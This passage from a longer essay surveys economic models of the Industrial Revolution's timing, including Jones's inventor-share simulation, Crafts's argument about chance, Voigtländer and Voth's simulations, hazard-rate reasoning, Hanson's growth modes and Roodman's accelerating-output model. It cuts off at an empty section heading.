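new ideas = δ × (researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The constant δ sets the overall pace. Jones sets λ at three quarters, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and φ at one half, so earlier discoveries help with later ones. Income per head can keep growing only if

λ / (1 − φ) > land's share in production

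With Jones's values, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is one third. If population doubles, technology eventually becomes about 2.8 times better, while crowding on the land cuts income by about a fifth, so income more than doubles. If the inequality ran the other way, technology and population could grow without limit, but nobody would escape subsistence. So even in this model a takeoff is inevitable only for some values, but the margin is wide. With λ and land's share unchanged, φ would have to be below −1.25 to prevent a takeoff, meaning that each discovery would make later ones much harder.

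Jones first ran the model from 25,000 BC with inventors always receiving 0.5 percent of output. Income barely moved for thousands of years and then shot up around the time of the Industrial Revolution. The model can therefore produce the general shape of a takeoff without any change in institutions. But Jones chose the constants to give roughly this result, and the simulated population was too high throughout.

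Jones then varied the inventors' share to match the population record exactly. Where population grew more slowly than the model predicted even with no inventors, Jones also reduced the economy's productivity to represent wars, plagues and famines. These are some of the resulting shares.

| Period | Inventors' share of output (percent) |
|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 0.003 |
| 5000–4000 BC | 0.37 |
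| 1000–1100 | 0.71 |
| 1500s | 0.44 |
| 1600s | 0 |
| 1700s | 0.88 |
| 1800s | 0.40 |
| 1900s | 5 (assumed) |

In this simulation, the world produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in the earliest period. Population growth contributed a factor of 108, help from earlier discoveries a factor of 4, and the higher share for inventors a factor of 245. Jones concluded that the increase in inventors' pay was the most important factor in the transition to modern growth, though he qualified this with "arguably" in a later abstract (Jones 2000).

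Jones also tested what would have happened if the inventors' share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4 percent. An industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. In this model, the takeoff didn't depend on better rewards for inventors, though they made it happen much sooner.

The lower share delays the great rise in world living standards during the twentieth century by 300 years, not the inventions of Watt and Arkwright, because Jones counts that rise as part of the Industrial Revolution. Jones assumed the inventors' share for the twentieth century and inferred the others from population, rather than measuring what inventors earned. The share for the 1600s is zero because world population stagnated between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty collapsed in China. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity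 in England began to grow in that same century.

The simulation also fits later history poorly. Its world population growth peaks in 2025, whereas actual growth peaked in the 1960s.

Jones's model suggests why earlier booms faded. Rewarding inventors well accomplishes little in a small population, because few people can respond. A society could adopt helpful institutions, grow richer for a while, then lose those institutions and slip back to its old income. By the twentieth century, the same improvement in institutions affected more than a billion people.

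### Luck with risky investments

Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti's *Was Prometheus Unbound by Chance?* (1997) focuses on risk rather than ideas. The most productive projects, such as a canal or a large mine, need a lot of money before they produce anything. A poor economy can afford only a few of them, and if they fail, it has no others to make up the loss. People therefore keep much of their savings in safe investments that earn little.

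Suppose each large project has an even chance of failing. A country that can afford only one loses everything half the time, while a country that can afford ten independent projects loses everything about once in a thousand times. Early success makes people richer, so they can save more and spread their money over more projects, which makes a total loss less likely. Early failure sends them back to the beginning. Two countries with the same people, laws and resources could therefore take off at very different dates.

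In this model, luck affects when growth starts but not whether it does, because a country that keeps trying will eventually have a long enough run of successes. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki 2022) therefore places it among the models in which an industrial revolution is inevitable.

If Acemoglu and Zilibotti are right, economies should become steadier as they approach takeoff, and Britain's recessions did tend to become milder after about 1670. But spreading risk cannot have been enough, because Dutch investors were exceptionally good at it and the Dutch Republic did not industrialise first. The model also fits canals and railways better than the early cotton mills, which were small enough for many owners to finance through relatives and partners.

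### Why extra land would have to come suddenly

In Aoki's own model, a takeoff is not inevitable. The model formalizes Pomeranz's argument that coal and American imports freed Britain from its shortage of land. In the model, people need a fixed amount of food and other farm goods before they want anything else, and in the Malthusian state, producing these takes everyone's labour. Farmers make some cloth and tools at home, but they do not get better at it. Manufacturing improves only when some people do it full time, so an economy in which everyone farms can stay poor for ever.

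More land can free some workers from farming, but only if the increase is fast. If land increases a little each generation, families raise more children, who need the extra food, and everyone keeps farming. If it increases a lot at once, there is more than enough food before population catches up, so some workers move into manufacturing, where practice makes them more productive. As incomes rise, families spend more on manufactured goods and less on having children, so population growth does not use up the gain.

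Aoki uses Pomeranz's figures to estimate how much Britain's effective land increased. Britain had about 23 million acres of crops and pasture. Coal replaced about 15 million acres of forest, and cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas replaced at least 25 million more acres. Together they multiplied Britain's effective land by 2.74. Cutting the population by almost two-thirds would have had the same effect on land per person. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the English, so in this model it could not have started an industrial revolution.

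The result depends heavily on one number, which describes how much people want manufactured goods relative to children. Aoki says it is difficult to measure and sets it at 1.35. At that value, effective land has to increase about 2.4 times for the economy to escape, so Pomeranz's acres are barely enough. Below about 0.86, the economy eventually escapes without any extra land. The data therefore do not show that Britain needed a jolt.

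The dates also fit badly. Aoki adds all the land at once, around 1725 or 1750, but the acreage figures describe Britain between about 1815 and 1830. Wrigley estimates that the coal burned in 1750 was equivalent to only about 4 million acres. So the extra land arrived over several generations, while the British population was growing quickly, which is close to the gradual increase that fails in the model. Aoki's economy also starts with everyone in farming, but only 58 percent of English workers farmed in 1522. And after the land is added, income per head grows by almost 2 percent a year, several times as fast as it did in Britain in the late eighteenth century.

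Even so, the model, unlike an acreage figure alone, explains why extra land can raise income permanently only if it changes what people do before population catches up.

### Combining what already exists

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) argues that the takeoff needs no special cause. People have always modified the things around them and combined them into new ones. A glider and an internal combustion engine, for example, make an aeroplane. Most combinations are useless, but people keep the few that are worthwhile and can use them as parts in later combinations.

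If M is the number of kinds of goods, the number added in each period is

q × [a₁M + a₂C(M,2) + a₃C(M,3) + a₄C(M,4)]

C(M,2) is the number of possible pairs, C(M,3) the number of possible groups of three, and so on. The chance of success, q, is small and constant. Each of a₁ to a₄ is smaller than the one before, because combining more things is less likely to work.

The number of combinations rises far faster than the number of goods. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, while 100 goods can form 4,950 pairs and almost 4 million groups of four. The list of goods hardly grows for a very long time, and then it explodes. Once groups of four dominate, the growth rate rises with roughly the cube of the number of goods, so each doubling takes about an eighth as long as the one before. This takeoff is even more abrupt than the one in Kremer's equation.

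Koppl and colleagues conclude that a takeoff was certain to happen, but that its arrival in England around 1800 was "largely accidental". They accept that rulers who seize other people's goods can delay it. In a story from the Roman writer Petronius, a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed to protect the value of gold. In the model, such behaviour lowers q but cannot prevent the takeoff as long as q stays above zero.

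If q had been 10 percent lower from AD 1 onwards, however, the world would not have reached the point it reached in 1800 until about 2000. Institutions that slightly raised or lowered the chance of success could therefore have moved the takeoff by centuries, so they mattered more for its date than the word "accidental" suggests.

The model's close match with history is also less impressive than it looks. Koppl and colleagues chose several of the model's nine parameters to fit world output since AD 1, so the takeoff's date partly reflects that fitting. They also took population from historical estimates. Population shot up after 1800, and more workers produce more output, so part of the model's rise in output comes directly from the population data.

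The number of people also doesn't affect how quickly new goods appear in the model. A hundred people with a hundred kinds of tools would invent as fast as a hundred million people with the same tools. Tasmania's loss of its bone tools is evidence against this, unless isolation somehow lowered the chance of success there.

### What each model takes as given

| Model | Taken as given | What starts the takeoff | What moves the date |
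|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Inventiveness per person | Ideas outpace population growth | Inventiveness and starting population |
| Galor and Weil | Parents' preferences | Schooling begins to pay | How fast population builds up |
| Hansen and Prescott | Productivity growth on farms and in factories | Factories become profitable | The factories' first disadvantage and rate of improvement |
| Jones | Inventors' share of output | Ideas outpace crowding on the land | Changes in that share |
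| Acemoglu and Zilibotti | Size and risk of projects | A run of successful investments | Luck |
| Aoki | Amount of land | A sudden gain in land | When the land arrives |
| Koppl and colleagues | Population and the chance of success | The number of combinations explodes | The chance of success and the goods available at the start |

A takeoff is inevitable in all but one of these models, but that is weak evidence that the real one was. Economists built the models to explain a takeoff they knew had happened, so a model in which growth stayed flat would have failed. The models also make a takeoff inevitable by assuming that some slow improvement never stops, but technology can go backwards, as it did in Tasmania. Kremer notes that a model in which people can lose techniques may settle into one of several states, including extinction, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

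Every model produces a long flat period and then a steep rise, so matching that curve cannot show which one is right. The models differ more in what they imply about the years before the rise. If Hansen and Prescott are right, records of early machines should show steady improvement even where nobody could yet use them at a profit. Jones's explanation would gain support if payments to inventors rose before growth did. Historians could look for this in patents, prizes and wages, at least in Britain after 1700. Galor and Weil's argument implies that parents in trades with fast-changing methods had fewer children and trained them for longer than parents in unchanging trades did. Parish registers and apprenticeship records could show whether this happened.

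The most useful evidence would be about productivity before 1600. Models with a feedback loop between population and ideas imply that productivity had been rising slowly for thousands of years, but the English wage records are too short and imprecise to distinguish such slow growth from stagnation.

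## Reasoning from a single event: how much was chance?

Even with perfect records of the years before 1600, historians would have only one industrial revolution to explain. Nobody can rerun history to see how often France would have industrialised first, or how often the takeoff would have come in 1500 or 2200. Economic historians therefore disagree about how much anyone can learn from a single result.

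### Crafts and the football match

Historians used to explain why England industrialised before France by looking for ways England was superior. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975) argued that this method could not work. He compared the problem to a football match. In the 1932–33 season Walsall, a small third-division club, beat Arsenal, that year's league champions, 2–0 in the FA Cup. Few people would bet on Walsall to win most of a long series of matches against Arsenal, and a journalist could explain how they won this one without claiming that they were the better team. We know that Arsenal were better because both clubs played dozens of other matches, but England and France raced to industrialise only once.

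Crafts also put the argument as a regression:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Y is the date of the breakthrough, the Xs are possible causes such as wages or science, each b is how far a cause moves the date, and e is the error term for everything else. There was only one industrial revolution, so there is only one value of Y, and countless combinations of causes fit it equally well. Some of the bs could even have the opposite sign from the one historians assume, in which case a feature of English life that they praise because England had it may have held England back.

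Most historians treated the error term as a measure of their ignorance and expected further research to shrink it. Crafts thought that much of it could be real randomness, because inventors were searching without knowing what they would find or when. Wages, markets and science could change the odds of success without determining who succeeded first. The historian Ralph Davis had considered whether the key inventions were accidents, but wrote that the economic historian "instinctively recoils" from such explanations.

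France could plausibly have industrialized first. According to the figures Crafts used, income per head grew by 27 percent in France and 29 percent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. By 1780 France made more than twice as much iron as Britain and used 11 million pounds of cotton a year to Britain's 7.4 million. The French also took out more patents in the first half of the century, and at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s they came close to inventing something like the spinning jenny. But France had almost three times as many people, so Britain used nearly twice as much cotton per person. The two economies grew at similar rates, but these figures don't show that they had reached the same level.

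By 1790 Britain was clearly ahead in the new industries, but Crafts warned against assuming that it was already ahead in the 1740s, because one success makes the next more likely. Suppose that two countries each have a 2 percent chance a year of making a first invention, and that success raises that country's yearly chance of making a second to 6 percent. Whichever country makes the first invention then has about a three-in-four chance of also being first to make the second, even though the two started as equals.

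A single result is weak evidence about the chances beforehand, so Crafts went too far when he wrote that England's win reveals nothing about them. A historian might start out thinking it equally likely that England had a two-in-three or a one-in-three chance of beating France. Learning that England won should raise the historian's confidence in the two-in-three chance from 50 to 67 percent. That increase is far too small to support a long list of English advantages.

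He did not claim that the Industrial Revolution was pure luck or that France was the likelier winner. He also separated "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?", which he thought was the more useful question. Someone in 1700 might have been almost certain that the key inventions would appear in Europe by 1800 without having any idea where.

### Objections to luck

The historian David Landes objected to explaining such a big change by small events, and continued the argument with Crafts in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (1995). But Crafts's argument does not require small events to have caused the whole change. Long-run conditions could have made a breakthrough likely, while small events determined who made it.

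Allen objects more specifically to Crafts's assumption that the French would have had the first industrial revolution if they had invented the key spinning machines first. He replies that a French spinning jenny would have gone unused, because French wages were too low for it to pay. The French state financed an automatic loom by Jacques Vaucanson and a steam tractor by Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, but neither found a commercial use. If Allen is right, luck in invention would not have been enough to start an industrial revolution in France.

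This depends on the jenny being clearly unprofitable in France, which is doubtful. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's calculation for a spinner who worked longer hours, using the machine for half of each day, 300 days a year. The French return rose from 2.5 to 18 percent, above the 15 percent that other investments paid. Crafts also found that a jenny would have returned about 30 percent in Philadelphia, where wages were even higher than in England, yet nobody there invented one. He suspects the American market was too small. France had a large market, so a French inventor with a slightly cheaper machine might have found customers.

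Allen's own account of the jenny also allows for chance. According to a story that he says may be apocryphal, Hargreaves got the idea when a spinning wheel fell on its side and kept turning. With the spindle now upright, he realised that one person could draw thread from many upright spindles at once. Even if developing the machine was the harder part, as Allen argues, the work could not start until somebody had the idea. If the story is true, the timing of that idea depended on an accident that high wages did not cause.

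### Replaying the race

*Why England?* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2006) uses a computer model to simulate industrialization many times. In the model, luck comes from the weather. A good harvest raises incomes, and people who have enough to eat spend more on manufactured goods. Workshops then buy more equipment, which gives craftsmen more chances to improve it. Good years tend to come in runs, because about 60 percent of a change in farm productivity carries over into the next year.

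They started the model in 1700 and ran it 1,000 times, for 150 years each time. They measured industrialisation by the share of workers in manufacturing, leaving out services. England began with 23 percent and typically reached 49 percent by 1850, while France began with 16 percent and reached 36.5 percent on average. France had less than a one in four chance of industrialising faster than Britain. Every English run ended well ahead of the best Chinese run.

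They then changed England's circumstances one at a time. These are the median results.

| Simulated England | Growth of income per head (percent a year) | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 0.34 | 49.1 |
| Without poor relief | 0.33 | 48.4 |
| With China's starting income | 0.13 | 28.2 |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15 | 4.6 |

The birth rate matters most because a fast-growing population has to share its equipment among more people. English couples married late, and later still when times were hard, so population growth did not use up the gains from a few good years. In the version with China's birth rate, population growth used up those gains.

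The result for China is less certain than it looks. Voigtländer and Voth took the Chinese birth rate from the period just before China's modern fall in fertility, long after 1700, and historians disagree about how far earlier Chinese families limited births. The simulation also gives China almost no chance of industrialising between 1700 and 1850, but it does not cover the Song boom or what might have happened by 2200.

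The French figure is probably too low. The model includes lucky harvests but not lucky inventions, the kind of luck Crafts had in mind. Adding them would make the results more varied, which usually improves the weaker country's chances. Voigtländer and Voth also used English growth between 1700 and 1860 to set the link between equipment and productivity, so their estimate may reflect England's luck. Any resulting error would affect the speed of growth in all three countries more than their order, which depends mainly on starting incomes and birth rates.

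An earlier working paper by Voigtländer and Voth, *Why England?*, used a different model, in which factories are profitable only once ordinary people can afford their goods. It put the chance of industrialising within a hundred years at almost 100 percent for England, 20 percent for France and less than 1 in 1,000 for China. The 20 percent is France's chance of industrialising at all in that time, while the similar figure in the later work is its chance of doing so before Britain.

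### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance of still waiting after t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

A constant hazard rate spreads the possible dates widely. At 20 percent per century, the working paper's figure for France, there is an even chance of waiting more than 310 years, a one-in-ten chance of waiting less than 50 years, and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than a thousand.

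A long delay may therefore be ordinary bad luck, with no special cause for historians to find. Crafts calculates from Allen's figures that the spinning jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built one. If the chance of somebody inventing it was 1 percent a year from then on, there was a 31 percent chance that nobody would have done so by 1765.

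The same formula gives the odds in a race. If England's hazard rate is h₁ and France's is h₂, England wins with probability h₁/(h₁ + h₂). A country twice as likely as its rival to succeed in any given year still loses one race in three.

Crafts suggested that the eighteenth century might have been almost certain to produce the key inventions. If so, the hazard rate, or the chance of success in a given year, must have been high. A 95 percent chance of success between 1700 and 1800 requires a rate of about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a society that kept trying for the previous ten thousand years would almost certainly have succeeded much earlier. The rate must therefore have risen a great deal by 1700, and explaining the date of the Industrial Revolution means explaining that rise.

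### Counting people instead of years

The simplest reason for the hazard rate to rise is Kremer's, that more people have more ideas. What matters is then the number of person-years, where one person living for one year counts as one. The chance of no takeoff becomes

S = e^(−cN)

where N is the number of person-years so far and c is the chance per person-year.

Jones used a table of world population estimates, including 4 million for 10,000 BC, 170 million for AD 1 and 610 million for 1700. Joining the estimates with straight lines gives about 205 billion person-years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about 482 billion between AD 1 and 1700. Seven-tenths of the total therefore came after AD 1, in only a seventh of the period.

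The early population figures are rough estimates, but even if they are off by a factor of two, more than half of the person-years came after AD 1. If the true population before AD 1 was twice as large as the table gives, the share after AD 1 falls from 70 to 54 percent. If it was half as large, the share rises to 82 percent.

To see how much this matters for the date, suppose there was an even chance of a takeoff between 10,000 BC and 1700. The table below compares a constant hazard rate with one that rises in proportion to population and one that rises with the square of population. Using the square would make sense if a larger population also left behind more knowledge for inventors to build on. For dates after 1800, the two rising rates are based on the assumption that population would have stayed at 900 million without industry.

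| Hazard rate | Chance of takeoff before AD 1 | One-in-ten chance by | Nine-in-ten chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45% | 8200 BC | AD 29,000 |
| Rises with population | 19% | 900 BC | AD 3500 |
| Rises with population squared | 6% | AD 330 | AD 2230 |

The faster the hazard rate rises, the more closely the possible dates bunch together. The middle 80 percent of them cover about 37,000 years if the rate is constant, 4,400 if it is proportional to population, and 1,900 if it is proportional to the square of population.

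The even chance by 1700 is only an assumption. The real takeoff may have been early or late for a world like ours, and one event cannot rule out either. If the hazard rate followed population, a 90 percent chance by 1700 would put the median takeoff date at about AD 10, making our history unusually slow. A 10 percent chance would put it at about AD 6000.

Treating all person-years alike is also unrealistic. A farmer in Peru could not contribute to a Eurasian invention before 1492, and no number of farmers in 3000 BC could have built a Newcomen engine without metal cylinders. The hazard rate for steam was probably close to zero for thousands of years, then rose in steps as people learned to cast cannon, dig deep mines and make a vacuum. Those steps would bunch the possible dates for steam more tightly than population alone does. But some of the steps may also have depended on luck, in which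 case part of the uncertainty about steam's date comes from uncertainty about when the cannon or the air pump would be invented.

### Farming began several times

Repeated cases would be better evidence than any formula, and the origin of farming provides some. People began farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. The American farmers cannot have learned from the Old World, because rising seas had already cut off the Americas. Farming began in all six places after the last ice age, although people with modern brains had lived through tens of thousands of years of it without farming.

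In 2001, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger attributed this pattern to climate. During the ice age, the weather changed too sharply from one decade to the next for people to rely on crops, and the air contained less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Farming became possible when the climate grew warmer and steadier. It then spread because farming societies could feed more people and tended to displace their neighbours.

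This suggests that luck had little to do with whether farming would appear within the ten thousand years after the ice age. Luck could still have shifted the date by thousands of years, because farming began in eastern North America more than five thousand years after it did in the Near East. Regional differences in plants and animals probably explain part of that gap, though.

Once Britain had industrialised, no other country could do so in the same way, because others could copy British machines, and cheap British cloth made it harder to start from nothing. The economist Chris Blattman suggested in a blog post that Britain's lead might be "all in the error term", since a gap of fifty or even two hundred years is short in the history of technology. A reader replied that whichever country industrialised first would become so dominant that it would hold back independent starts elsewhere. The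 lack of a second independent industrial revolution is therefore almost no evidence of how likely one was. Even if France would have industrialised independently fifty years later, Britain's lead would have prevented us from observing it.

The Americas come closest to a separate trial. They had cities, states and farms before 1492, but no industry. By Kremer's figures, they had only about 14 million people around 1500, roughly 3 percent of the world's population. Many later estimates are several times higher, but even by those the Americas had far fewer person-years than the Old World. Their failure to industrialise is therefore weak evidence about how much was chance.

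### What if William of Orange had failed?

Historians can also imagine one event going differently and work out what would have followed. Most such stories are about battles and the deaths of leaders, and few writers have suggested that without Newcomen there would be no modern economy. *Unmaking the West* (2006), a more careful collection edited by Philip Tetlock, Richard Ned Lebow and Geoffrey Parker, examines whether Europe's rise could have failed. Its essays were meant to change as little of the real past as possible and to consider whether later events would have pushed history back towards its old course.

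In his chapter, Goldstone supposes that William of Orange's invasion of England had failed in 1688, leaving England with a Catholic king friendly to France. He argues that English experimental science might then have lost its freedom, and that steam-powered industry might never have developed. The change needed is small, since a cannonball grazed William's shoulder in 1690 and could easily have killed him.

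Each link in that story is possible, but the whole chain is less likely than any one link. If each of four links has a 70 percent chance, the chain has a 24 percent chance. English productivity was also growing well before 1688, and Papin and others had already begun work that led to the steam engine. William's defeat might have moved or delayed the Industrial Revolution, but preventing it would have required other countries to keep failing to industrialize too.

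Experts are not very consistent when they judge such stories. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists how likely Europe's rise had been, and had them imagine in detail how it might have gone wrong. Picturing the alternatives made them seem so much more likely that the probabilities people gave for the actual outcome and for all the alternatives could add up to more than 100 percent. Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes the actual outcome seem inevitable. Counterfactuals are therefore better for finding out which events an alternative history would need than for estimating its probability.

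### Place, century and millennium

*Explaining large historical change* (2020) argues that large historical developments are deeply contingent and that the scale at which we study them matters. How much of the Industrial Revolution we attribute to chance depends on that scale.

Chance had the most influence on which country in north-western Europe went first. Britain was probably the favourite, because it had cheap coal, skilled mechanics and higher incomes than France. But a reasonable guess is that France had about a one in four chance of going first, and it could have been higher. China was much less likely to industrialise between 1700 and 1850, though this judgment is based more on its falling output per head than on the exact odds in a simulation.

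Luck also partly determined the century in which the takeoff came. Given no takeoff by 1600, the chance of one in the next two hundred years would be 12 percent if the hazard rate followed population and 29 percent if it followed the square of population. Both figures are probably too low, because Europeans by then had printing and good metalworking, and soon had the science of air pressure. Even so, a few failed inventors or a long war could have delayed the takeoff by a century. A takeoff two centuries earlier is harder to imagine, except as a boom in hand-powered textiles that might not have lasted.

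Chance mattered less to the timing on a scale of thousands of years. The world of 8000 BC had about as many people as a single large city has today, and they lacked almost every technique that industry needed. A Roman industrial revolution is harder to rule out by population size, since three-tenths of the person-years came before AD 1, but the Romans lacked too many of the necessary inventions. We can be much less sure how late the Industrial Revolution could have come. Every earlier boom had faded, and if England's had too, the next good opportunity might have been centuries away.

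## World output over ten thousand years: one acceleration or separate steps?

Several researchers have compared the Industrial Revolution with what came before and after by looking for a pattern in world output over ten thousand years or more. There are two competing readings of this record. In the first, growth has always tended to speed up as the world economy got larger, and the Industrial Revolution continued that trend. In the second, output grew at one slow rate for thousands of years and then jumped to a faster one.

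The growth rates below are derived from estimates in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), which assembled them from earlier historians' work.

| Period | Growth of world output (percent a year) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005 | 15,000 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07 | 950 |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 420 |
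| 1500–1820 | 0.31 | 220 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4 | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4 | 21 |

The table appears to show one long acceleration, interrupted during the first millennium AD and again since 1973. But without the rows between 1000 and 1950, it would show only a slow farming rate and a fast industrial one.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast based on a single accelerating curve has failed. *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extrapolated from two thousand years of population growth to predict the day on which the population would become infinite. That day has passed, and about 8 billion people are alive.

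The doomsday curve tracked world population well for a long time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that its inventors fitted it to 24 population estimates, and that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was larger than the curve implied. On a curve of this shape, population doubles whenever the time left until doomsday halves, so it should have doubled between 1994 and 2010. By the figures Roodman uses, it rose by 23 percent, from 5.6 to 6.9 billion.

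Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record with data up to 2023. In this fit, growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. The hyperbola therefore describes about three centuries of history instead of two thousand years.

The failure of the population curve doesn't settle what happens to output, which can keep accelerating if income per head rises fast enough.

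### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson modeled growth as separate steps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The figures here come from his May 2000 revision. Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. Each exponential, which he calls a growth mode, grows at its own constant rate. The fastest one starts so small that it makes no visible difference for a very long time, then overtakes the others.

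| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

On average, this sum missed the estimates by 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004.

Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode was. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry took longer than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried a formula in which the speed of the changeover can vary:

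output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a describes how far the new mode replaces the old instead of working alongside it. The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a).

Hanson estimated a, which sets how abruptly a new growth mode takes over, at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. When the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, its weight in the overall growth rate is 0.4 percent for farming and 45 percent for industry. These estimates imply that farming had little effect on growth until it was already large, then changed the rate abruptly, while industry raised growth when it was still small. Hanson thinks this makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial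 techniques improved farming.

This version needs only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Oddly, industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020, so most twentieth-century output is attributed to the earlier modes.

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed it would resemble the earlier ones. Farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those two numbers gives a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. The date was harder to forecast because hunting and farming had each multiplied world output a few hundred times before the next mode took over, but industry passed the same multiples in 1976 and 1996 and no new mode began. Other ways of counting put the change between 2067 and 2120.

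The forecast also changed a lot with the method. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within the next fifty years. The abstract of a later version gives the doubling time in days. Four years is more than a hundred times as long as 1.3 weeks, though all these figures come from nearly the same history.

Hanson tested the method by using only the data up to 1900. The sum of four modes implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, implied 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060. He concluded that the dates were less reliable than the growth rates.

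### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman, who then worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, went back to the single curve and added chance. Roughly, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shock

Y is world output, s is a constant, and δ allows for things that wear out or that people forget. B is the scale effect, as b is in Kremer's equation. Output grows exponentially if B is zero and hyperbolically if B is above zero. Because the shocks carry forward, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth.

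Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data for 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from 2019 output, half of the model's possible futures explode by 2047. Three other selections of the data give median explosion years of 2041, 2060 and 2073. The forecast dates from June 2020, when Roodman finished the paper, although the paper appeared on a preprint server only in May 2026.

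Infinite output would break the laws of physics, and Roodman does not expect it. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could crash as well as accelerate. In one simulation where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then falls to zero.

Because the model includes chance, it can also be used to measure how unusual the Industrial Revolution was. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and compared its predicted range for 1820 with actual output. Under the model, output as high as the actual figure had a probability of about 10 percent. He reported this in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), an essay critical of the single curve.

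One such surprise would mean little, but output was also high relative to the model's predictions in 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has moved steadily lower in the predicted range. The model treats shocks as independent, so long runs above or below its predictions should be rare. Roodman's test puts the probability of runs this persistent at less than 1 percent. The single curve captures the overall acceleration but misses something about the industrial period.

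The model also allows a wide range of takeoff dates. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman restarts it from 10,000 BC, about a quarter of the simulated histories take off before AD 1. So even if growth has always tended to accelerate, the Industrial Revolution need not have come near 1800.

Roodman's equation fits income per head poorly, which barely moved for thousands of years and then rose steeply. When he fitted it to this series, income per head reached infinity before 6600 BC in the typical simulation.

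### How much anyone knows about the ancient economy

Both readings depend on ancient population figures that Garfinkel considers close to guesses. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman found that the writers had copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A database made for climate research puts the possible error at 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900.

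Hanson used a 1984 paper's estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BC, but that figure may be an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the paper's land area by its population density and got 9.65 million. If the larger number were right, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and there would be no steady hunting mode.

Ancient output is even less certain than ancient population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BC and before, and for most dates up to 1500 he assumes that income per head rose and fell with population. That makes income per head fall between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. For the ancient world, his output series is essentially the population series with a small adjustment.

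Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population alone, without the more elaborate treatment of shocks. He started at 10,000 BC and added one date at a time. The scale effect could not be distinguished from zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made the effect positive earlier, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

He also points out a problem with fitting the curve to the whole record. If the world economy had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2 percent a year afterwards, fitting the equation would still give a positive scale effect, even though growth had jumped only once. So a good fit to data that include the Industrial Revolution can't show that growth was already accelerating beforehand.

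When Roodman cut the oldest output figures by almost two-thirds and left modern ones nearly unchanged, his median date for the explosion moved only from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying the oldest figures by 2.7 moved it to 2043. The forecast is robust to errors in the ancient data largely because it depends so little on them, so it is poor evidence that growth was accelerating in ancient times.

Garfinkel leans towards a single transition partly because most economic historians do. Growth sped up first in Britain, while China had about thirty times as many people and little new technology. Differences between modern countries also suggest that population size is not the main cause of growth. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and institutions explain that gap far better than population does. Kremer's point that ideas travel between countries explains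 why China need not have led, but not why the change was so local.

### Is one curve simpler?

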